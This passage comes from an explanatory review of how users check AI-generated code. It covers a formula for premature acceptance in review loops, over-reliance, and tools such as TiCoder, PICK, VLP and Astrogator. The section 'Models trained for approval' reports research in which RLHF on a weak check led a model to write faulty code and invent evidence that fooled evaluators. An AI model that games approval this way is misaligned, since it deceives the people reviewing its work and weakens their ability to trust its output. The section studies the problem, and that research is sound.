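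If every revision were perfect, the total would rise only to 500. *S* cannot exceed *s*, because a user who misses the error the first time has already accepted the code and stopped reviewing it.

| Chance of noticing the error (*s*) | Success if *r* = 0.5 | Success if *r* = 0.8 | Success if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 26% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 65% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 88% | 90% |

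Starting from *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, perfect revisions would add 6 percentage points. Raising *s* to 0.7 would add 21.

The model assumes that rounds are independent, that users never object to a correct program and that they have unlimited time. None of these assumptions is quite true. Later rounds may be easier, because a user who has just noticed an error will probably recognise it if it comes back, or harder, if a revision replaces an obvious error with a subtle one. But the limit on *S* doesn't depend on later rounds, because the loop cannot repair a program that the user accepted in the first round.

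The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that users always notice half of the errors and never notice the other half. The average *s* is still 0.5, but users keep going until they have fixed every error they can notice, so *S* rises from 44% to 50%. This may be closer to the SQL task, where about half of the first explanations did not expose the error. If so, extra rounds would do almost nothing for programs whose errors users can't notice.

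For IntelliExplain's SQL users, *s* was at most about 0.57, if sending a correction counts as noticing an error. The formula matches their 22% success rate if *r* was also about 0.22, meaning that about 22% of their corrections in each round led to a correct query. This *r* is much lower than the 0.8 in the example because it covers everything between noticing an error and getting a correct program, including whether the user describes the error correctly. Better feedback and revisions could therefore have raised the success rate a lot, but not above about 57%.

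### Better first drafts and rarer errors

Newer models write more programs correctly at the first attempt, which changes what acceptance means. Let *c* be the share of first programs that are correct, and assume again that users never object to a correct one. The probability that a program is correct, given that the user accepted it at the first reading, is

c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − s))

With *c* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.5, 70 of every 100 programs are correct. Users accept all 70, along with 15 of the 30 faulty ones, so 82% of the programs they accept are correct. With *c* = 0.95, users accept 95 correct programs and an average of 2.5 faulty ones, so 97% of the programs they accept are correct.

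An accepted program is more likely to be correct when the model is better, even if the user is no more observant. But the user's review also contributes less, raising the share of correct programs from 95% to 97% with the better model, compared with 70% to 82% with the weaker one.

This assumes that users stay equally alert, but they may not. Someone who has approved 19 good programs in a row has little reason to read the twentieth carefully. If *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when *c* is 0.95, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time. If users stop reading altogether, the figure is 95%, which is still higher than when users carefully review a model that is right 70% of the time.

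However, users' loss of vigilance can outweigh a smaller improvement in the model. With *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6, users accept 4 faulty programs in every 100. If *c* rises to 0.95 but *s* drops to 0.1, they accept 4.5.

We don't yet know whether vigilance falls this far in the review loop when errors become rare. An experiment could test this by giving one group many faulty programs and another group few, then comparing how often each group noticed the same errors. Some indirect evidence suggests that trust makes people check less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in an AI tool examined its output less critically. But this correlation can't show whether the tool's good record caused the confidence.

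### Reassurance, effort and repetition

An explanation that leaves out the error also gives the user a reason to stop checking. All ten of IntelliExplain's users said the SQL explanations could help them understand the meaning and logic of the queries, yet they left nearly four out of five queries wrong. They may well have understood the explanations, but when an explanation fluently restates the right question, users can feel they have checked the query when they have only understood the explanation.

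O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments with other kinds of AI advice in which explanations also made people rely more on the system, whether or not it was right. This is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting output that one should have rejected or checked. In Kaufman and Murali's study, the programmers who judged assertions were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none.

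People also rely on an AI more when checking its output takes a lot of effort, according to research that O'Brien and colleagues cite. Someone who cannot read code can compare a restated question with the original in a few seconds, but checking the answer is much harder. IntelliExplain's SQL users saw only three sample rows from each table, so they could not work out the answer by hand even if they wanted to. After reading the restatement and looking at the results, they could do little else but approve the query or give up.

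Shorter explanations are quicker to read, but they do not solve the problem of users accepting faulty code too early. Yan and colleagues shortened theirs partly because they thought lengthy explanations could make users lose interest. A quick review is not necessarily careless, though, since IntelliExplain's SQL users were faster than users of plain GPT-3.5 and still corrected more queries.

In later rounds, users also have to work out what has changed, and some participants missed small changes. In the Python conversation where a participant had to reword a correct objection, the system had responded to the original objection by repeating its description word for word. The participant could tell from the failing tests that the program was still wrong, but an SQL user would have had to notice this from the text and the query results. Users who expect a revision to contain the change they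 asked for may read the new explanation less carefully than the first.

### Models trained for approval

The model's training may also contribute to users accepting faulty code too early. Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve certain kinds of wrong answer, this process can reward the model for producing them.

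In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with code. They used a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, and APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. They had too few human ratings to train a second model on, so they first watched how people judge programs. Because their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, they rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B whenever its program passed the two easiest official tests for a problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

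This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with their judgements less strongly (0.49).

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one.

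| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Faulty programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the model was trained, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although its accuracy had barely improved. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they were no less diligent. Nine of the ten made more mistakes with the trained model's programs. With so few evaluators, the increase is only just significant (p = 0.049).

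The trained model's faulty programs were harder to catch, partly because they often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while faulty programs from before the training typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from before the training. The trained model also divided its code into fewer named parts and used more complicated logic, so evaluators found the code harder to read and relied more on their tests.

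In the formula, *s* fell from 0.70 to 0.52. With *r* = 0.8, the share of faulty programs that a review loop would eventually repair would fall from about 66% to 47%. Premature acceptance is not limited to non-experts. Even before the training, these evaluators accepted nearly three in ten faulty programs, although they could read the code, test it and spend nine minutes on it.

Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment that is closer to the review loop because participants judged an explanation. A model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They wrongly accepted 41.0% of the incorrect answers before the model was trained and 65.1% afterward. When the training used a different reward, based on general human preferences, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model's arguments were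 more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this second experiment. The system that gave out rewards had no access to the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The stories given to the model during training were cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right and could mainly learn to be persuasive.

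Chandna and colleagues then retrained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the general reward and the full stories. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they withheld part of the text again, accuracy dropped to little better than chance, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model as well as the missing text. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of the design, meant to reflect what human judges can realistically check, but the original paper did not mention it.

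The programming experiment is less affected, but about a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and the model could write only 384 tokens (words or parts of words) per program. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat either human evaluation. The limit could explain the unreadable code, but it doesn't explain why faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests so often, which follows more directly from a reward for passing easy tests.

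The programming result probably holds for a model trained on a weak check, but the effect may differ in size under normal training. The models were also small and are now old. A model trained on the official tests instead of the two easiest ones misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the weak check rather than training itself.

The "Complete" button is the most obvious weak check in a review loop. Using it as a training reward would favour explanations that users approve, including those that leave out an error. Chandna and colleagues write that training on feedback from users, rather than hired raters, has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems. IntelliExplain did not train its model on users' responses, so its results do not include this effect.

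### What people do to check AI-written code

Outside experiments, people choose how much to check. In the summer of 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who write code, most of them at US universities, to describe one recent task they had done with an AI tool and how they decided the output was acceptable. The team analysed 527 accounts.

Just over half of the researchers (52.8%) mentioned running the code to check it. Other common checks were inspecting the output, reading the code and looking at plots. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running a program reveals crashes, but a query that returns the wrong countries still runs without an error. Like IntelliExplain's SQL users, these researchers often did not know what the right answer should look like, because they were exploring data or simulating something they could not observe.

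More and less experienced programmers checked the tool's work similarly. But the less experienced rated the tool's ability to do the task above their own, while the more experienced did the reverse. A person who thinks the tool is the better programmer may see little point in questioning its work.

Respondents' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. A user's confidence may therefore reflect trust in the model more than any checking they did.

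These accounts are limited evidence because each person described a single episode from memory and may have left out checks that seemed too obvious to mention. O'Brien and colleagues also counted phrases such as "I tested the suggestion" as running the code, unless the person clearly meant automated tests, so the true share who wrote tests could be higher than 3%. All the respondents programmed as part of their research, whereas non-experts have fewer ways to check code.

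In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) describe how people can gradually stop checking AI's work during a longer project. They used three surveys and four focus groups to follow 43 senior software engineering students through a university course in which teams of four or five designed and built a web application with AI.

Some students left design decisions to the AI and then accepted code they could no longer evaluate. They were stuck with a program they had created but did not understand, which made them depend on the AI even more. One student called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". Cassee and colleagues identify three pressures behind this: unfamiliar technology, deadlines outside the students' control and an expectation that they would use AI. Most non-expert users of a review loop face at least the first pressure. Some of the students escaped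 it by learning the technology during the project, but these users can't.

The students' experience suggests another reason the rounds may not be independent. Every change that a user accepts without understanding makes the next explanation harder to judge, because that explanation describes a program the user has lost track of. IntelliExplain's short tasks could not show this, since each question started afresh.

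Some students kept their judgement throughout despite the pressure, and others regained it after the course relaxed its deadlines and added a lecture and a lab on working with AI. This suggests that time pressure and lack of knowledge contributed to the problem, although the study had no comparison group. Cassee and colleagues also don't report how common the problem was. They could detect it only in the students' own words, because their fixed survey questions missed it.

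Both studies rely on what people say about their behaviour. Records of what users open, run and reread before they approve a program would be better evidence. Ideally, researchers would also check later whether the program was correct, because they can't use a record of approvals alone to tell justified trust from premature acceptance.

### The cost of too much review

Users could avoid most premature acceptance by objecting to everything, but then they would ask the model to change programs that were already right. Both formulas above ignore such false alarms. To include them, let *f* be the probability that a user objects to a correct program, and *b* the probability that the resulting revision breaks it. If nobody repairs what a false alarm breaks, the review does more good than harm only when

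c·f·b < (1 − c)·S

The left side is the share of programs that the review breaks, and the right side is the share that it repairs. If *S* is 44% and the model writes 70% of programs correctly, users could break up to 19% of the correct programs before the review did more harm than good. If the model writes 95% correctly, that limit falls to about 2.3%.

Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study wrongly rejected 26% of correct assertions. If users of a review loop did the same with correct programs, and one in ten of the resulting revisions introduced an error, they would break 2.6% of the correct programs. With the better model, they would do slightly more harm than good. This example is only illustrative, because judging an assertion is a different task and nobody has measured *b* for the review loop. Some users would also notice and undo the errors. But advice to "be more critical" could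 still backfire with a model that is usually right, unless it makes people better at telling faulty programs from correct ones.

Review also takes time. Professional developers already spend a substantial share of their GitHub Copilot sessions checking its suggestions, according to a study that O'Brien and colleagues cite. They also cite an experiment in which people relied on an AI less, but put in more effort, when they had to engage with the task before seeing its answer.

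As models improve, users repair fewer faulty programs per hour of review. Suppose that each review takes 90 seconds, the average for IntelliExplain's SQL users, and that users' feedback leads to repairs in 44% of faulty programs. Reviewing 100 programs takes two and a half hours. If 30 of them are faulty, users repair about 13, which takes 11 minutes of review per repair. If 5 are faulty, they repair about 2, which takes more than an hour per repair.

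How long a user should spend checking a program depends on what it is for. A restaurant manager who wants a rough count of last month's bookings can reasonably accept a small risk of error and stop after one reading. If the same manager uses a program to calculate wages, a single error could affect every employee each month until somebody notices it.

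## Checks that catch what a reader of explanations misses

The shop owner from the discount example could read the program's description carefully and still miss the error, because the description doesn't cover orders of exactly 100 dollars. But the owner would probably notice it if the system showed the question, "Should an order of 100 dollars cost 100 dollars?" Some newer tools show users questions like this. Others keep the written explanation but use fixed rules and formal checks, which make it harder for the model to omit a detail.

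### How a test case exposes a hidden error

A tool first has to find out that 100 dollars is the amount worth asking about. It can have the model write several programs for the same request and look for inputs on which they disagree. Suppose the model writes three versions of the discount program:

| Order total | A: 10% off above 100 | B: 10% off from 100 | C: 10 dollars off from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
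| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 180 | 180 | 190 |

A description such as "applies the discount to orders that qualify" fits all three programs. An order of 50 dollars doesn't help either, because they all return the same price. But if the owner says that an order of 100 dollars should cost 90, the tool can discard program A. If the owner also says that an order of 200 dollars should cost 180, it can discard program C. That leaves B, the correct one, without the owner having to make any decisions about code.

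*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, presents TiCoder, a 2024 tool that automates this procedure for Python. The model writes a set of programs and a set of test cases from the user's request. TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs into those that pass and those that fail. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. A test that expects 90 dollars for an order of 100 scores 1/2, because B and C pass and A fails. A test that expects 50 dollars for an order of 50 scores 0.

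TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether it matches what they want. The user can also answer that the test makes no sense, for example if it takes the square root of a negative number. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the answer and picks another test. At the end, it returns the tests the user approved and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

In an example from the paper, a function should recognise lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The task allows only two groups of letters, but a model can easily write a function that also accepts `aa_bb_cc`. An explanation that repeats the wording of the request would hide this error, but the user can expose it just by saying whether `aa_bb_cc` should count.

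### What approving tests achieves

In TiCoder's user study, 15 programmers had to find the correct program among five, where the other four were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. Each participant did one task without tests, one in which they approved or rejected two tests, and one in which they stated the expected output for two tests. TiCoder used correct answers to remove one or two of the five programs.

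| Measure | No tests | Approve or reject | State the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.001). The improvement from stating the output and the differences in time could be due to chance. Both methods significantly reduced the load participants reported, probably because they had fewer programs to read.

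The shorter list may also explain part of the gain in accuracy. Someone guessing would be right one time in five with the full list, but one time in three or four after TiCoder removed some programs.

These participants could read and run the remaining programs. A non-expert could answer the same questions about tests but would then have to accept TiCoder's top choice. Fakhoury and colleagues estimated how often that choice would be correct by replacing the user with a reference solution that always answered correctly. After up to five yes-or-no answers, the top program from GPT-4-turbo was correct for 83.1% of the MBPP tasks, compared with 69.8% without TiCoder.

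When the simulated user also corrected the expected outputs, the figure was 85.7%. (The abstract gives an average gain of about 46 percentage points across all models with this method. The paper's detailed results average out at about 33.5 points, and the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models gained only 16 to 22.)

Real users sometimes give wrong answers. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with this answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. Such a mistake can make TiCoder fail where it would have succeeded, because it then discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a test they are unsure about.

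### When none of the programs is right

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that tolerates some wrong answers and can reveal that every program is wrong. PICK works with three specialised languages. Regular expressions define patterns of text, such as dates. Access policies define who may read or change what. Linear temporal logic defines how a system may behave over time, for example that whenever a red light is on, a blue light must be on then or later.

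The user sees two concrete examples at a time and accepts each one, rejects it, or marks it "unsure". For an access policy, an example might be a request by an accountant in training to edit a financial document. PICK discards a candidate only after it has conflicted with two of the user's answers, so a single mistaken answer does less harm. Users can also review and change their earlier answers, which can bring back a discarded candidate.

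In one experiment, the task was to write a pattern that recognised valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy, and all four of the model's candidates were wrong. One accepted only two-digit years, two rejected 31 January, and the last accepted any digits in the right places. If the user marked 01/31/2024 as valid, that would count against the first three, and marking 99/99/2024 as invalid would count against the last. A second pair of answers like these would eliminate all four, so the user would know that the model had failed without reading any of the patterns.

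Prasad and colleagues recruited online three groups of 50 people with programming experience. One group chose from a list of candidates without examples. The other two used PICK, one with the candidates visible and one with them hidden.

| Task | List only | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
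| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did significantly better than the list group on the *a* and *b* words, the dates and the accounting policy, but only one of them did on the times and the grading policy. Hiding the candidates made no significant difference, which suggests that people can judge examples just as well without seeing the code. But these participants had all programmed before, so the study doesn't show how well complete beginners would do.

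In a separate experiment, PICK users who were not expected to know temporal logic reached the correct formula in 56% of cases, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. However, the trained people had to write the formula themselves, while PICK's users only had to judge examples, and the correct formula was always among the candidates. The higher rate therefore reflects the easier task more than the novices' understanding of temporal logic.

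The gain on the dates may also partly reflect a tendency to reject too much, which would have helped on the one task where rejecting everything was right. In the access-policy experiment, PICK's users were two to four times as likely as the list group to reject every policy, although one was correct.

Prasad and colleagues argue that ending with no policy is safer than accepting one with a subtle error. This makes sense for a rule about who can edit legal documents, but a user who wants a rough count and ends with no result has mainly lost time. The researchers did not report how much time PICK takes, because people working online may do other things at the same time.

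If no candidate is left, the user can reword the request. PICK then applies the earlier answers to the new candidates, so the user does not have to repeat them. Reusing answers could also help catch revisions that break working code. If the shop owner has already confirmed the price of an order that includes cents, a revised program that rounds to whole dollars will fail that example.

### Errors that no example covers

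Examples can expose an error only if one of them triggers it. If all three discount programs applied the discount only above 100 dollars, they would return the same price for an order of exactly 100 dollars, and nothing would prompt TiCoder to show that case to the user.

One remedy is to make the candidates more varied. Prasad and colleagues suggest using several models or deliberately changing a candidate. Replacing "more than" with "at least" in the discount program would create a version that differs only at 100 dollars, and the tool could then ask the user about that amount. Software can calculate where two candidates differ in the languages PICK supports, but Python has no general method, so TiCoder depends on tests the model writes.

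Sometimes the user doesn't know the right output, such as the number of left-handed winners at the tennis tournament. A test can also pass for the wrong reason. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that numpy, a Python package for calculations, is installed. The obvious test, loading numpy, can pass even if the package isn't installed, because the current folder contains a file called `numpy.py`.

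### Explanations that fixed rules derive from the code

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, have users review text again, but fixed rules produce most of it. Their system, verifiable literate programming (VLP), works in five steps:

1. The model writes a Python program and, where possible, adds assertions, the conditions that must hold when the program runs.
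2. Fixed rules translate the program into structured English. They copy variable names and conditions, so the text for the discount program would still contain `total > 100`. Where this would be unreadable, as with many calls to ready-made functions, the model writes a short phrase instead.
3. The model splits the user's request into separate requirements and links them to lines of the text. It flags requirements that no line fulfils, lines that no requirement asks for, and lines that seem to conflict with the request or settle something it left open.
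4. The user sees each flagged line with the text around it and a question. They can accept the suggested change, keep the line or write a comment. The model then revises the program, and the system updates the text.
5. Once the user has approved the text, software checks the program against the assertions with bounded model checking. It treats the inputs as unknowns and searches all possible runs up to a certain length for one that breaks a condition. A model also checks whether the program uses ready-made functions properly. If either check fails, the program goes back for repair.

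The shop owner might see the line about totals above 100 alongside the question, "Should an order of exactly 100 dollars also get the discount?" This has the advantages of both an example and an explanation, because the owner gets a concrete case and can see which line it concerns.

Before building VLP, Yuan and colleagues collected about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that more than 80% of each model's bugs were visible in such text. By comparison, only about half of IntelliExplain's SQL restatements exposed the error. But the reviewers in Yuan's study were experienced programmers who also had the error messages and test cases, so they knew what to look for.

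Between 44% and 47% of the bugs visible in the text came from requests that left something unspecified. For example, the model might drop records that the user wanted to keep. Most of the bugs that readers could not see in the text involved how ready-made functions work, so VLP checks those functions separately.

### Who supplied the feedback

VLP raised pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the required checks, from 28.7%–73.2% to 65.4%–93.5%. The ranges cover two models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and two sets of tasks, one of 1,140 general programming problems and one based on 30 finance papers.

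A language model played the user and supplied the feedback for these figures. It could see the reference solution but could only answer VLP's questions. The figures therefore show how well VLP works when the user knows exactly what the program should do and can recognise it in the text. They don't show how often a non-expert would answer correctly.

Yuan and colleagues also tested VLP with four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. They used eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed at first and compared VLP with three other methods, so each method had only 16 attempts. VLP's success rate fell between the simulated results for the two models. This suggests that the simulation did not greatly overestimate VLP's success rate, but four inexperienced participants are too few to show much about non-experts as a group.

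The simulated user also did better with VLP than with TiCoder or PING, whose plain-English comments users can edit. VLP still failed when a requirement appeared nowhere in the request. For example, one task required a particular way of recording deleted files that neither the text nor the questions could reveal. The model also sometimes failed to apply the user's correct feedback to several parts of the program at once.

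VLP can take a lot of effort to use. With GPT-5.4, it generated about 9 questions per general task and 86 per finance task, or roughly one for every four lines of code. More than a third of the user's answers to these questions would not have changed the code. The real participants were noticeably slower with VLP on short tasks, although they rated it highest for finding errors and understanding the code. A non-expert facing 86 questions might well start accepting suggestions without reading them.

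Flags may also distract users from errors in unflagged text. VLP's interface opens the parts of the text that contain a flagged line and keeps the rest folded, so users are unlikely to notice an error in the folded parts. The result depends heavily on what the model flags. When Yuan and colleagues removed the links between the request and the text, GPT-5.4's pass@1 on a harder set of tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3%.

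Missing an unflagged error counts against VLP only if the user would have found it without the flags, and few users would carefully read a description of a program with more than 300 lines, which is about the length of the finance programs. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether flags make users miss errors they would otherwise find. Researchers could do so by planting errors in unflagged lines and comparing how many people find them with and without flags elsewhere.

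### Approving the request before the code

With VLP, users approve a description of the code. Councilman and colleagues instead propose that users approve a precise version of their own request, which software then compares with the code. Their system, Astrogator, checks code written in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers.

The user would read a formal query such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"` and decide whether it is what they meant. The query looks like ordinary English, but every word has a fixed meaning. A verifier then works out what the program would do and checks that behavior against the query.

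A formal query can expose misunderstandings that a casual reader would miss. Councilman and colleagues give the example request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". In Ansible, this could mean copying the file within the remote computer, from the controlling computer to the remote one, or from the remote computer to the controlling one. They meant copying within the remote computer, but all six language models they tested wrote programs that copied from the controlling computer to the remote one. The query has to name the computers, so the user can see the difference.

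The query also leaves out details that a non-expert can't judge. For example, it contains only the name "numpy", although the package is called `python3-numpy` in Debian, a version of Linux. Astrogator looks up the right name in a database of such facts, so the user doesn't have to know it.

Councilman and colleagues found that Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones across 21 tasks. Failing to verify a correct program does little harm because the model can write another, but missing an incorrect one is more serious if the user takes the program as proven.

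These figures measure only the verifier. The study did not test whether a model can turn requests into good queries or whether users notice a wrong query. Astrogator can list assumptions that the program makes beyond the query, such as that a tool is already installed, but the evaluation accepted programs without showing anyone these assumptions.

Earlier work offers some evidence that people can learn such languages. Kuhn and Bergel (2013), in *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language*, used a restricted form of English to document software and automatically checked the documentation against the code. In their experiment, people learned and understood this language faster and more easily than other formal languages. But people who find a language easier to understand may still be unable to spot a wrong query written in it.

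A formal check enforces only what the user has approved. If a user approves a query that copies a file in the wrong direction, the verifier will reject the programs that do what the user wanted. VLP's assertions have the same weakness. If the user approves only the condition that a sorting program's result must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The user would also have to require that the result contain the same elements as the original list.

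Councilman and colleagues reply that no method can avoid this, because only the user knows what they want. Formal checks are still useful because they reduce what the user has to judge. A user who has approved the right query doesn't have to worry about package names, and one who has approved both conditions for sorting doesn't have to understand how the program sorts.

### Smaller changes to the interface

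A simpler measure is for the model to ask a clarifying question before it writes any code. This would have helped with the IntelliExplain questions that asked for a sorted list without giving the order. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, one such tool, ClarifyGPT, generally asked fewer questions than VLP but led to fewer correct programs. Questions asked before the code exists can't catch errors the model makes while writing it.

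Highlighting what changed between rounds could help users who overlook small revisions, but none of these studies tested it. PICK can optionally highlight the differences between two examples, but Prasad and colleagues did not test that feature either.

Highlighting differences would also work better on explanations generated by fixed rules than on those written by a model. A model may reword its explanation when the code has not changed, or repeat the old wording when it has. Fixed rules always produce the same words for the same code, so a highlighted difference would nearly always reflect a real change, except in the phrases that VLP leaves to the model.

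Another idea is to make users say what they expect before they see the program's answer. Virk and Liu's participants missed many flaws despite a highlighted warning about AI mistakes, so telling people to be careful is probably not enough. One of TiCoder's two versions tested a form of this idea by making users state the output themselves. They chose the correct program less often than users who approved or rejected tests (64% against 84%), though the study was too small to show the difference was real.

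On the task with the missing number, half of the people who had to commit to an answer got it wrong, so requiring an answer introduced errors. But it also revealed a misunderstanding that asking for approval may have hidden, because people who approved 0 may have worked it out or may have agreed with whatever was on the screen.

Some evidence suggests that participants were not just agreeing. In another task, all the participants who could approve or reject tests rejected one that accepted `Hello_world` as lowercase text. But that error is easy to see. It would be more informative to show people the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the wrong answer 3 and count how many approve it.

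A tool could also combine the two versions. It would first ask for the expected output. If the user's answer differed from what most of the programs returned, it would then show both answers and ask the user to choose. Someone who had answered 3 would see 0 and could reread "starting from 0" before TiCoder discarded any programs. This would add one decision, and only when the two answers differed.
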